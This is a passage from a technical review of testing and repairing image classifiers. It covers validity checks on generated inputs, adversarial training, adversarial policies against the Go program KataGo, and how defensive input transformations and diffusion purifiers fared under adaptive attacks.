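Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, both trained on the same images as the model under test. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training data and sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of ordinary images, in this case 0.01%. DAIV needs a second set of images from outside the domain, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and uses the threshold that best separates the two sets. Its score also accounts for the decoder's uncertainty about each pixel.

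Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average and call this a good match. Their detailed counts are much less encouraging:

| Validator | Images | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | MNIST | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 |
| SelfOracle | MNIST | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 |
| DAIV | SVHN | 40 of 70 | 78 of 296 |
| SelfOracle | SVHN | 29 of 70 | 47 of 296 |
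| Both | ImageNet | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 |

Most of the images were valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people on 96% of the handwritten digits. SelfOracle agreed with people on 83% and DAIV on 67%. Accepting every image would also have agreed with people more often than either validator on house numbers, and as often as both on ImageNet.

The validators did badly because they measure similarity to the training data, which is not what people judge. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so a little grey noise raises the reconstruction error without making the digit harder to read. ImageNet, by contrast, contains so many textures that the autoencoder can rebuild almost anything, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, so both would accept a 5 that has turned into a well-formed 6.

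A strict threshold is especially harmful in robustness testing. Suppose 1% of a sign classifier's training photographs show dusk, and the tester sets the validator to reject the 1% of ordinary images with the largest reconstruction errors. If dusk photographs are the hardest to rebuild, the validator will reject all of them, along with any dusk variants that the generator makes. Those variants may be the failures the tester was looking for. This kind of loss occurred with DLFuzz's handwritten digits, where DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 that people accepted, while SelfOracle rejected none.

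Other automatic scores have similar limits. Arif and colleagues use Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features of altered and ordinary images, but found that images with equal scores could be either recognisable or unrecognisable. They therefore keep severe changes and report estimated validity alongside robustness, so that users can decide what is acceptable. Merabishvili and colleagues' digits all passed an automatic screen for similarity and classifier confidence, but the assessors then rejected more than half of those made without truncation.

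Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, measured how typical a network's internal activity was for the class it predicted. Images of random noise scored as clearly atypical, but clothing images rotated until the network misclassified them had scores that overlapped with those of ordinary images in most classes. A threshold on this score would remove noise but let many of the rotated images through.

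A mixture of automatic and human checking seems more promising. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power grids. The company adds artificial snow to Korean photographs to prepare its models for Canada, and sometimes the snow hides the equipment. Their method works as follows:

1. People label some pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid.
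2. A classifier learns from these labels, using 13 measures of how the two images differ.
3. It judges the remaining pairs, and the tester accepts the judgements in which it is confident.
4. People label a few of the uncertain pairs, the classifier retrains, and the process repeats.

With equal human effort, this approach reached 97% accuracy on average. Using all 13 measures improved accuracy by about 5 points over one single-measure method and 15 over another, which used reconstruction error. Asking people about the uncertain pairs added another 7.5 points. The approach still takes considerable labour, because people had to check all the pairs used for training, which made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the total in the comparison. The validator also has to be trained on such labels for each new domain.

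Testers can prevent some invalid inputs before the search begins. Merlo and colleagues start with a wide range for each transformation, look at random examples, and narrow the range until the images keep their meaning. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, as Zhang and Sui's fuzzer does.

### Which inputs to label first

When people can label only part of a test set, the order matters. One approach starts with the inputs about which the model is least certain. The DeepGini score measures uncertainty from the probabilities *p_i* that the model gives to the classes:

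$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ. It is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 for the output (0.5, 0.5) and 1 − (0.9801 + 0.0001) = 0.0198 for (0.99, 0.01), so a tester would label the first input long before the second.

In a 2022 replication study, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella confirmed that DeepGini puts errors earlier in the queue than methods based on neuron coverage or surprise. They also found that simpler scores did equally well, including the probability of the model's top class. DeepGini and the top probability always give the same order with two classes, but they can differ with three. For example, DeepGini ranks (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), with scores of 0.56 and 0.5, while the top probability ranks them the other way round.

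All these methods rank confident mistakes last, so a tester may run out of time before reaching a stop sign that the model is 99% sure is a speed limit sign. When the inputs come from a generator, those ranked first may not be real failures, because the model should be uncertain about an image halfway between a 3 and a 5. A tester can guard against both problems by setting aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample.

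### Grouping failures by likely cause

A list of confirmed failures can still include thousands of examples of the same weakness. Zhang and Sui's 75,208 traffic-sign failures, for example, came from at most 45 photographs. At ten seconds per failure, looking at all of them would take about 209 hours, while looking at five from each photograph would take less than 40 minutes.

Grouping by seed helps, but several seeds may fail for the same reason. To find such cases, a tester can use a network to extract visual features from each failing image, then cluster the images by those features. Someone then looks at a few images from each cluster and suggests a cause, such as glare on the upper half of the sign. Riccio and Tonella cite an experiment by Attaoui and colleagues in which people identified common causes from sets of 5 images at least as well as from sets of 10 to 15.

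Failures that look alike may have different causes. If every failure in a cluster has glare and a tilted sign, either could be responsible, or only the combination. The tester can find out by adding glare and tilt separately to signs that the model reads correctly. If only glare causes errors, it is probably the cause of the cluster, and developers can work on it.

### Signs that the list is unreliable

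Disagreement between assessors is an early warning. In Riccio and Tonella's study, they agreed on the validity of at least 93% of each tool's handwritten digits but only 68 to 76% of its house numbers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) recommends measuring both the share of images marked "Unsure" and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

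Here *P_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *P_e* is the rate expected by chance. If two assessors each call 90% of images valid, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Also showing the assessors some unaltered images can reveal whether the generator made the images hard to read or the originals already were.

It is also a warning sign if most of the listed failures come from a few seeds. Those seeds may expose a real weakness, but they may also be mislabelled or nearly unreadable, in which case every variant has the same problem. The tester should inspect the seeds before the variants.

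Repeating the search with a tighter limit on change also helps. If most failures disappear, they depended on the largest changes, which are the most likely to have altered the label. Some of them may still be real. In Maryam and colleagues' experiments, reducing the initial search step to a tenth cut the autoencoder's handwritten-digit failures from 99 to 4, but people had confirmed 36 of the 99 as real.

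## Repairing the model, and measuring whether the repair generalises

When a programmer corrects a faulty line in ordinary software, the correction usually works for every input that triggered the fault. A neural network has no single faulty line to correct, so developers train it further on the failures they found, which may not fix similar failures that the search missed. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz testing based data augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks*, compare this with a known problem in automatic program repair, where a tool can produce a patch that passes all the available tests but is still wrong because the tests cover only part of what the program should do.

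### From a list of failures to a repaired model

A repair that allows a fair test afterwards has six steps:

1. Before the search begins, divide the seeds into two groups. Failures from the first group may go into training, while the second group stays out of it.
2. Label the confirmed failures from the first group.
3. Mix them with the original training data.
4. Train a new network on the mixture, or fine-tune the old one, which means continuing its training for a short time from its present weights.
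5. Search for failures again, using the repaired model and the second group of seeds. Also test kinds of change that the generator did not supply.
6. Repeat the ordinary accuracy test.

Many tools skip the labelling and give each variant the label of its seed. If the search has turned a 5 into a 6, training the network on that variant as a 5 teaches it a mistake. When there are too many failures to label, the tester has to choose which ones to label. The 2025 thesis *Enhancing the Reliability of Intelligent Software Systems Through Novel Automated Testing Approaches* proposes combining the scores of several selection methods, so that the choice does not depend on the weaknesses of any single method.

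Step 3 includes the original data because a network trained only on dark, blurred signs can become worse at reading clear ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs a test generator inside every training step. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

*θ* is the network's weights and *L* is the loss. The inner maximum is a search for the variant of each training image, within the limit *ε*, that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those variants. In practice, the program takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on each one using the current weights, updates the weights once, and moves on to the next batch.

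Ordinary data augmentation trains on random variants and minimises their average loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the maximum. If a sign has a loss of 0.1 on nine variants and 3.0 on the tenth, the average is 0.39, so the one bad variant has a limited effect on training. Adversarial training would use the tenth variant alone.

Adversarial training also avoids a weakness of retraining once on a list of failures. The list describes the model as it was when the search ran. Once the weights change, the model may classify every listed image correctly and still fail on others close by. Adversarial training searches again after every update, but this makes each update slower. With ten PGD steps per image, an update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so a week of training becomes about eleven weeks.

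Adversarial training protects only against the changes that the search is allowed to make. PGD also only approximates the maximum loss, so even within the limit *ε* there can be worse variants that the network never trained on.

### Searching for useful training variants

Gao and colleagues' tool, Sensei, applies a similar idea to data augmentation. It uses a genetic search to look for the most suitable variant of each training image while the network trains. A faster version, Sensei-SA, skips augmentation where it seems unnecessary. Gao and colleagues report that, in tests on 15 models and five image datasets, Sensei improved every model's robust accuracy over the best earlier method, by an average of 5.5% and a maximum of 11.9%. Sensei-SA cut average training time by 25% and still improved robust accuracy.

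An industrial case study, *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, also found that augmentation by genetic search produced a more robust image classifier than two random methods. The developers interviewed for the study wanted such tools to work on a variety of tasks without slowing training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, start from a set of tests that already exists and ask which of them are worth training on. They argue that the value of a test for a network depends on what retraining with it achieves, which coverage does not measure. Their alternative estimates how much further the loss could rise near a test input *x′* that came from the seed *x₀*:

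$$c(x') = \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x' - x_0,\ g\rangle$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss at *x′*. The first term is the most the loss could rise in a full step from the seed if the gradient stayed the same, and the second is the part of that rise that *x′* has already achieved. Take two pixels with gradients of 3 and −1, and let *ε* be 0.1. The first term is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. If *x′* differs from the seed only by +0.1 in the first pixel, the second term is 0.3 and the score is 0.1. If it also differs by −0.1 in the second pixel, the score is zero, and no small permitted step would raise the loss further.

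This formula is for the L∞ limit. For the L2 limit, which caps the overall distance from the seed, Wang and colleagues use only *ε* times the length of the gradient. This value is exact at the seed but overstates the remaining room once a test has moved uphill.

Their best-known selection rule takes equal numbers of tests from the two ends of the ranking, so the network trains on both strong and weak examples. Another rule samples evenly across the range. Wang and colleagues retrained networks on 1 to 10% of the available tests and measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples from PGD and its single-step version. Their rules beat the uncertainty score DeepGini in all but one case. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points on every dataset.

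They also built a fuzzer that uses the new measure and compared it with ADAPT, a fuzzer that uses coverage. Each ran for 20 minutes:

| Images | Failures found, RobOT | Failures found, ADAPT | Reported robustness, RobOT | Reported robustness, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| House numbers | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
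| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT found more failures than RobOT on every dataset, but retraining on them improved robustness less. This is good evidence against judging a generator by the number of failures it finds. The comparison favours RobOT, though, because its fuzzer follows the gradient, as do the two attacks used to measure robustness.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing generalisation. They retrained networks on adversarial examples from the two attacks, then tested them on inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. On average, robustness to these inputs was 18.6%, 26.4% and 23.1% lower, respectively, than robustness to the attacks. With the two-ended selection rule, the retrained CIFAR-10 network's robustness was only 18 to 25%, depending on the tool.

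Even the main results may overstate robustness. Wang and colleagues define robustness by attacks on the model being scored, but describe their validation data as one set of 20,000 adversarial examples per dataset. If they made that set before retraining, the scores measure resistance to those earlier attacks, not to new attacks on the repaired network.

### Metamorphic relations as training data

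All these methods look for variants that are difficult for the model. In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) add variants whether or not the model fails on them. They argue that a network learns something from two images with a known relation that it does not learn from two unrelated images, for example that a digit keeps its meaning when tilted.

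Their experiment kept the size of the training set fixed. For one relation, they replaced 90 of the 1,500 handwritten digits with changed copies of 90 others, so that the set contained 90 related pairs. The five relations they tried were rotation, shifting, scaling, elastic distortion and vertical mirroring (for 0, 1 and 8 only). They report that the network trained with the related pairs was significantly more accurate in each case, with *p*-values between 0.000 and 0.042.

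The evidence is weak. The paper reports no accuracies, so the gains could be tiny, and the results for the five relations come from different training set sizes and proportions of changed images. If the researchers also tried other settings, some of the statistically significant results could be due to chance. Finally, the test images were new digits from the ordinary collection, so the results measure accuracy rather than robustness.

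### What a gain of 77 points measures

FuzzInsight, the study that compared the running times of coverage criteria, reports a much larger improvement. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures from a fuzzer guided by one coverage criterion, then tested it on failures from runs guided by other criteria. Averaged over the criteria, the results were:

| Images | Failing images | Accuracy on held-out failures, before | After |
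|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 163,327 | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 261,509 | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 190,984 | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

The mean gain was 77.5 percentage points, and Vekariya and colleagues reported a mean accuracy loss of 0.37 points on the original test sets. Their results show that the networks could learn to handle the kinds of variant in the experiment. Three features of the design make it hard to conclude more.

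The fuzzer saved only images that these particular networks misclassified, so another network trained on the same data would probably classify some of them correctly. Any change to the weights could therefore produce part of the gain. Retraining a control network for equally long on ordinary photographs would show how large that part is.

The held-out failures also closely resemble the training failures, because every run used the same starting photographs and transformations and differed only in the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-100, there were about 125 failing images for each of the 7,400 starting photographs. A network could train on a foggy picture of a particular lorry and then be tested on a slightly foggier picture of the same lorry. Success on such a test does not show how the network would handle a new lorry, or a kind of weather that the fuzzer did not imitate.

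The small loss on ordinary images calls for the same caution, because the starting photographs, or seeds, came from the original test sets. During retraining, the networks saw altered copies of many test images with their correct labels, which should help them keep classifying those images correctly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the original test set rose by about 3.5 points with Equalized Sampling, which drew failures from up to 99.4% of the seeds. With TensorFuzz's seed selection, which used about a tenth of them, accuracy fell by 42.8 points. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on a narrow set of seeds. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the networks had memorised the photographs whose copies they trained on. Only test images that had never served as seeds could distinguish the two explanations.

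The average also does not show a serious loss on the ordinary traffic signs. Accuracy on these fell from 99.69% by 2.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the criterion, so the network went from misreading about 40 signs in the test set to misreading between 290 and 430. For a car that mostly encounters clear signs, this repair could do more harm than good.

### Testing on changes that the repair did not use

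A better design keeps some families of transformations out of the repair. The tester could retrain on failures from brightness and blur, then test on fog and rotation, using photographs not used in training. To cover the worst case, the tester could also choose an attack not used in training and generate new adversarial inputs against the repaired network.

The comparison also needs a control model, trained for the same time and with the same number of extra images, but using images with random brightness and blur instead of failures found by the search. Any advantage over this control comes from the search.

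The numbers in this example are invented. The tester has 2,000 new photographs of signs for every row except the second:

| Test | Original network | Random variants added | Found failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Brightness and blur failures from the training seeds | 0% | 55% | 88% |
| Random brightness and blur, new photographs | 80% | 89% | 93% |
| Fog, new photographs | 72% | 75% | 76% |
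| Rotation, new photographs | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| New attack | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Reporting only the 88-point gain in the second row would overstate how well the repair generalises. On new photographs with the same kinds of change, the gain is 13 points, and random variants alone achieve nine of them. Results on fog improve by four points, of which the search contributes at most one. Results on rotation and the attack hardly change.

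Because the rows start from different accuracies, it helps to calculate the share of errors that the repair removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{1 - a_{\text{before}}}$$

For brightness and blur, this is (0.93 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 65%. For fog, it is 0.04 / 0.28, or 14%. The invented repair therefore made the network much more robust to the changes in its training data, but only slightly more robust to others. The one-point difference for rotation could easily be chance with 2,000 photographs, so the tester should not conclude that the repair made the network worse at handling rotation.

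How well a repair appears to generalise depends on which families are used for the repair and which are left out. Fog and blur both remove fine detail, so training on blur may help the network handle fog more than rotation. With four families, the tester can repair the network four times, leaving out a different family each time, and report all four results. Reporting them all also makes it harder to pick a flattering combination.

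The held-out tests stay independent only if the tester does not use them to decide when to stop. RobOT retrains the network until it reaches a required score on a validation set. That is a sensible stopping rule, but the final score on that set is likely to be too high, so a fair estimate needs another set that nobody has looked at.

A robust accuracy figure also depends on the dataset, the permitted changes and the strength of the attack. RobOT's 27% on CIFAR-10 comes from small networks and attacks of 2021, so it does not indicate how robust the best image classifiers of 2026 are. RobustBench is a public benchmark created to make such figures comparable. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) cites RobustBench as part of its evidence that image classifiers still fail badly on adversarial inputs, despite years of work on defences.

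### Go programs that lose to new opponents

Tseng and colleagues chose the board game Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there. The best programs play far better than any human, and an opponent can make only legal moves. The programs also had a known weakness to work on. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lures its opponent into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although it loses to human amateurs.

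KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The improved program defended well against the original adversary. But when researchers trained that adversary further against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* still suggests that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical.

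Tseng and colleagues tested that hope on later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. The program played about 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

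They then trained adversaries against each defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network but could not see its weights. Go programs play better when they search more positions before each move, so the amount of search matters. KataGo is already superhuman at 64:

| Defence | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
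| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. Most of the other successful attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not reliably apply what they had learned about one to the next.

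The adversarial training shows how misleading old tests can be. After nine rounds, the program beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, typically losing only a few percent of games to each, so it looked robust by that test. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, and the gift adversary needed about 6%.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at the same setting. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle in their experiment was the computing power needed to find those attacks, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. They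 also suggest defences that keep learning while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. No later published study appears to have tested these ideas in Go.

The Go results matter most for systems such as malware detectors, which have determined opponents. Developers of these systems should create a new attack after every repair and report how much computing power it needed as well as how often it succeeded. The usual problems for a traffic-sign classifier, such as fog and glare, do not adapt to repairs, so photographs of conditions left out of the repair are a more useful test for it.

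## What defensive transformations do, and how they fared under attack

Unlike the repairs described so far, a defensive transformation changes the input rather than the model. If *f* is the model and *g* is the transformation, the system's answer for input *x* is *f(g(x))*. Developers like this approach because the same transformation can protect many models, and they do not have to predict the attack. From 2017 on, researchers reported good results for a series of such defences. Later tests, using attacks that took the defence into account, lowered many of those results, some to zero.

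### Why a mild operation can undo an attack

An adversarial change combines thousands of tiny effects on the loss. In the earlier example, they raised the loss by 1.5 and left the correct class with a probability of about 22%. The effects add up only because every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the loss. If a slight shift of the image reversed a quarter of them, the total increase would fall to 0.75, and the correct class would keep a probability of about 47%. The sign in the photograph would still be easy to recognize after the same shift because its shape covers hundreds of pixels.

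Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five operations on ImageNet photographs.

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. The defence kept 3 bits per colour, which gives 8 levels instead of 256, so each level replaces about 32 old ones. If an attacker raises a value by 4, rounding removes the change about seven times in eight. Otherwise, the value crosses into the next level, and rounding enlarges the change from 4 to about 32.

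They applied JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, at a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

Cropping and rescaling changes the position and size of the attacker's pattern. The program cuts 30 random 90 by 90 pixel squares from a 224 by 224 pixel image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the model's predictions.

Total-variance minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and builds the simplest image that fits the rest. It looks for the image *z* that minimises

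$$\lVert M \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

*M* is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others, so the first term measures how far *z* departs from the kept pixels. TV(*z*) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. A row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 14, 10, 10 has a variation of 8, and changing one pixel by 4 removes all of it. The row 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 has a variation of 80, but removing it requires changes totalling at least 160. The method therefore tends to erase faint speckles and keep edges.

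Image quilting replaces every part of an image with a similar patch from a library of a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken from clean photographs. The result therefore contains no pixel that the attacker altered.

A sixth operation, random resizing and padding, comes from a 2018 defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then adds black borders of random widths to bring it to 331 by 331. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and the attacker can't know which one the system will use.

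### The first results

The network that Guo and colleagues defended labelled 76% of ordinary photographs correctly, but the attacks almost always succeeded when it had no defence. Cropping raised accuracy on the attacked images to 40 to 60%, and total-variance minimisation and quilting raised it to 30 to 40%. Retraining the network on transformed images helped much more. With quilting, the retrained network resisted 80 to 90% of the attacks made against the original network.

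In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about the transformation. The last column shows a rival defence, a larger network trained on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method:

| Attack | Cropping | Total-variance minimisation | Quilting | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
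| The same, repeated | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations look far better than the rival network against every attack except the one that network was trained on. But the researchers pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because the attacker knew all of the rival defence and only part of theirs.

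### When the attacker knows the transformation

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Guo and colleagues expected their two best defences, total-variance minimisation and quilting, to be hard to attack this way, because both involve random choices and steps whose gradients are difficult to calculate. They left testing this to future work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, made that attempt. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an ordinary attack. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. These are four of them:

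| Defence | Images | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest of the five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

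The defences made failing inputs harder for a gradient search to find but did not remove them. Cihang Xie's group had dismissed an attack on the full range of random sizes and positions as computationally impossible, but it turned out to be practical.

A network with adversarial training alone kept about 47% accuracy under the same limit, so adding thermometer encoding lowered robustness. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training did not help. Adversarial training was one of only two defences whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce.

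They list signs that an evaluation has overestimated a defence, and a tester can check for these with any attack tool:

- an attack without access to the network succeeds more often than one with full access;
- random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed;
- allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, although it could simply replace the picture.

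Many later defences had the same weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, re-examined newer defences, including one that blends each input with other images before classifying it. One lesson is that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason for using it.

*Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) cites evidence that randomised defences work against attackers with limited knowledge and fail against those with full knowledge. The 2017 figures were therefore valid for the situation they measured, but a poor guide to how the defence would perform once it became public.

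### Purification by a diffusion model

The most ambitious transformation rebuilds the whole image with a generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model for this. DiffPure first adds noise to the suspect image *x*:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

Here *η* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and *α* falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If *α* is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A common limit lets an attacker change each value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The noise's standard deviation is about five times that limit, so the noise obscures the attacker's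 pattern.

There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that the model may rebuild a different object. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Neither result guarantees a correct label. The upper limit is never smaller than the attacker's change, so it would hold even if purification removed nothing.

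On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. Against three different kinds of attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 55% to 71%, whereas networks trained against one kind fell below 8% on at least one of the others. DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and could not correct changes in colour.

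These figures came from an adaptive attack, so the researchers had not repeated the mistake of 2017. But calculating exact gradients through so many steps takes more memory than a graphics card has, and they used a method that saves memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this method made the attack much weaker. With the same attack and the same limit, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with the memory-saving gradients and 46.84% with more useful ones. Three other purifiers did worse:

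| Purifier | Earlier style of attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP guides the diffusion model to stay close to the input image. This helped against the earlier attack, but under the stronger one GDMP had higher robust accuracy without the guidance (38.44%), apparently because a purifier that stays close to its input also preserves more of the attack. Guidance by a measure of visual structure gave the best accuracy on ordinary images but cut robust accuracy to 6.88%.

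Lee and Kim also proposed a better purifier, which repeats the process eight times with gradually more noise. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, well below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet it did slightly better than the adversarially trained network, with 42.15% against 39.11%, but there the attack on the purifier ran for only 20 steps instead of 200. Placing a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from 69.03% to between 53% and 58%, whereas the original DiffPure experiments had found an improvement.

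### Where purification stands in 2026

Later tests agree with the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy separately and obtained 45.83% on attacked images and 90.49% on ordinary ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original gains as overestimates.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an even lower result for a diffusion purifier. The purifier seems to be Lee and Kim's, since the paper quotes the same earlier accuracy of 42.15%. Of the images the system had classified correctly before the attack, an average of 28.1% were still classified correctly afterwards. Robust accuracy, which also counts the images it had misclassified before the attack, was 19.9%. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 42.15%, because the new attack may have allowed larger changes to the images. The attack took two days on two data-centre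 graphics cards, which helps to explain why weak evaluations are so common.

Recent research on purifiers uses more demanding tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that DiffPure's developers used, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, and adds a longer attack with exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) also uses adaptive attacks, but measures robust accuracy on only 512 images because of the computation required. When accuracy is near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between purifiers in separate papers are weak evidence that one is more robust.

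The term "purification" may be an overstatement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely restore the clean image and mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's change. Diffusion purifiers also noticeably alter unattacked images, while blurring and JPEG compression leave such images nearly unchanged.

Diffusion purifiers keep some accuracy under adaptive attack, so they have done better than the transformations of 2017 and 2018. How much they keep is less certain, because each improvement in the attacks has lowered the estimate.

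### Why training wears a random defence away

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that defences relying on random transformations have failed so far only through bad luck, and that a better transformation will be found.

A random transformation usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so developers train the model on transformed images to recover it. The training aims for invariance, where the model gives an image the same label with or without the transformation. If the model *f* became perfectly invariant to the transformation *g*, then *f(g(x)) = f(x)* would hold for every image *x*. Any adversarial image that fooled the model without the transformation would also fool it with the transformation, so the defense would offer no protection.

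They illustrate the steps in between with a toy problem. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 for one class and on +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier looks only at whether the number is positive. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, and the attacker can shift any input by up to *ε*. Setting *ε* to 0.5 and the noise's standard deviation to 1 in their formulas gives these results:

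| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Inputs correct both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

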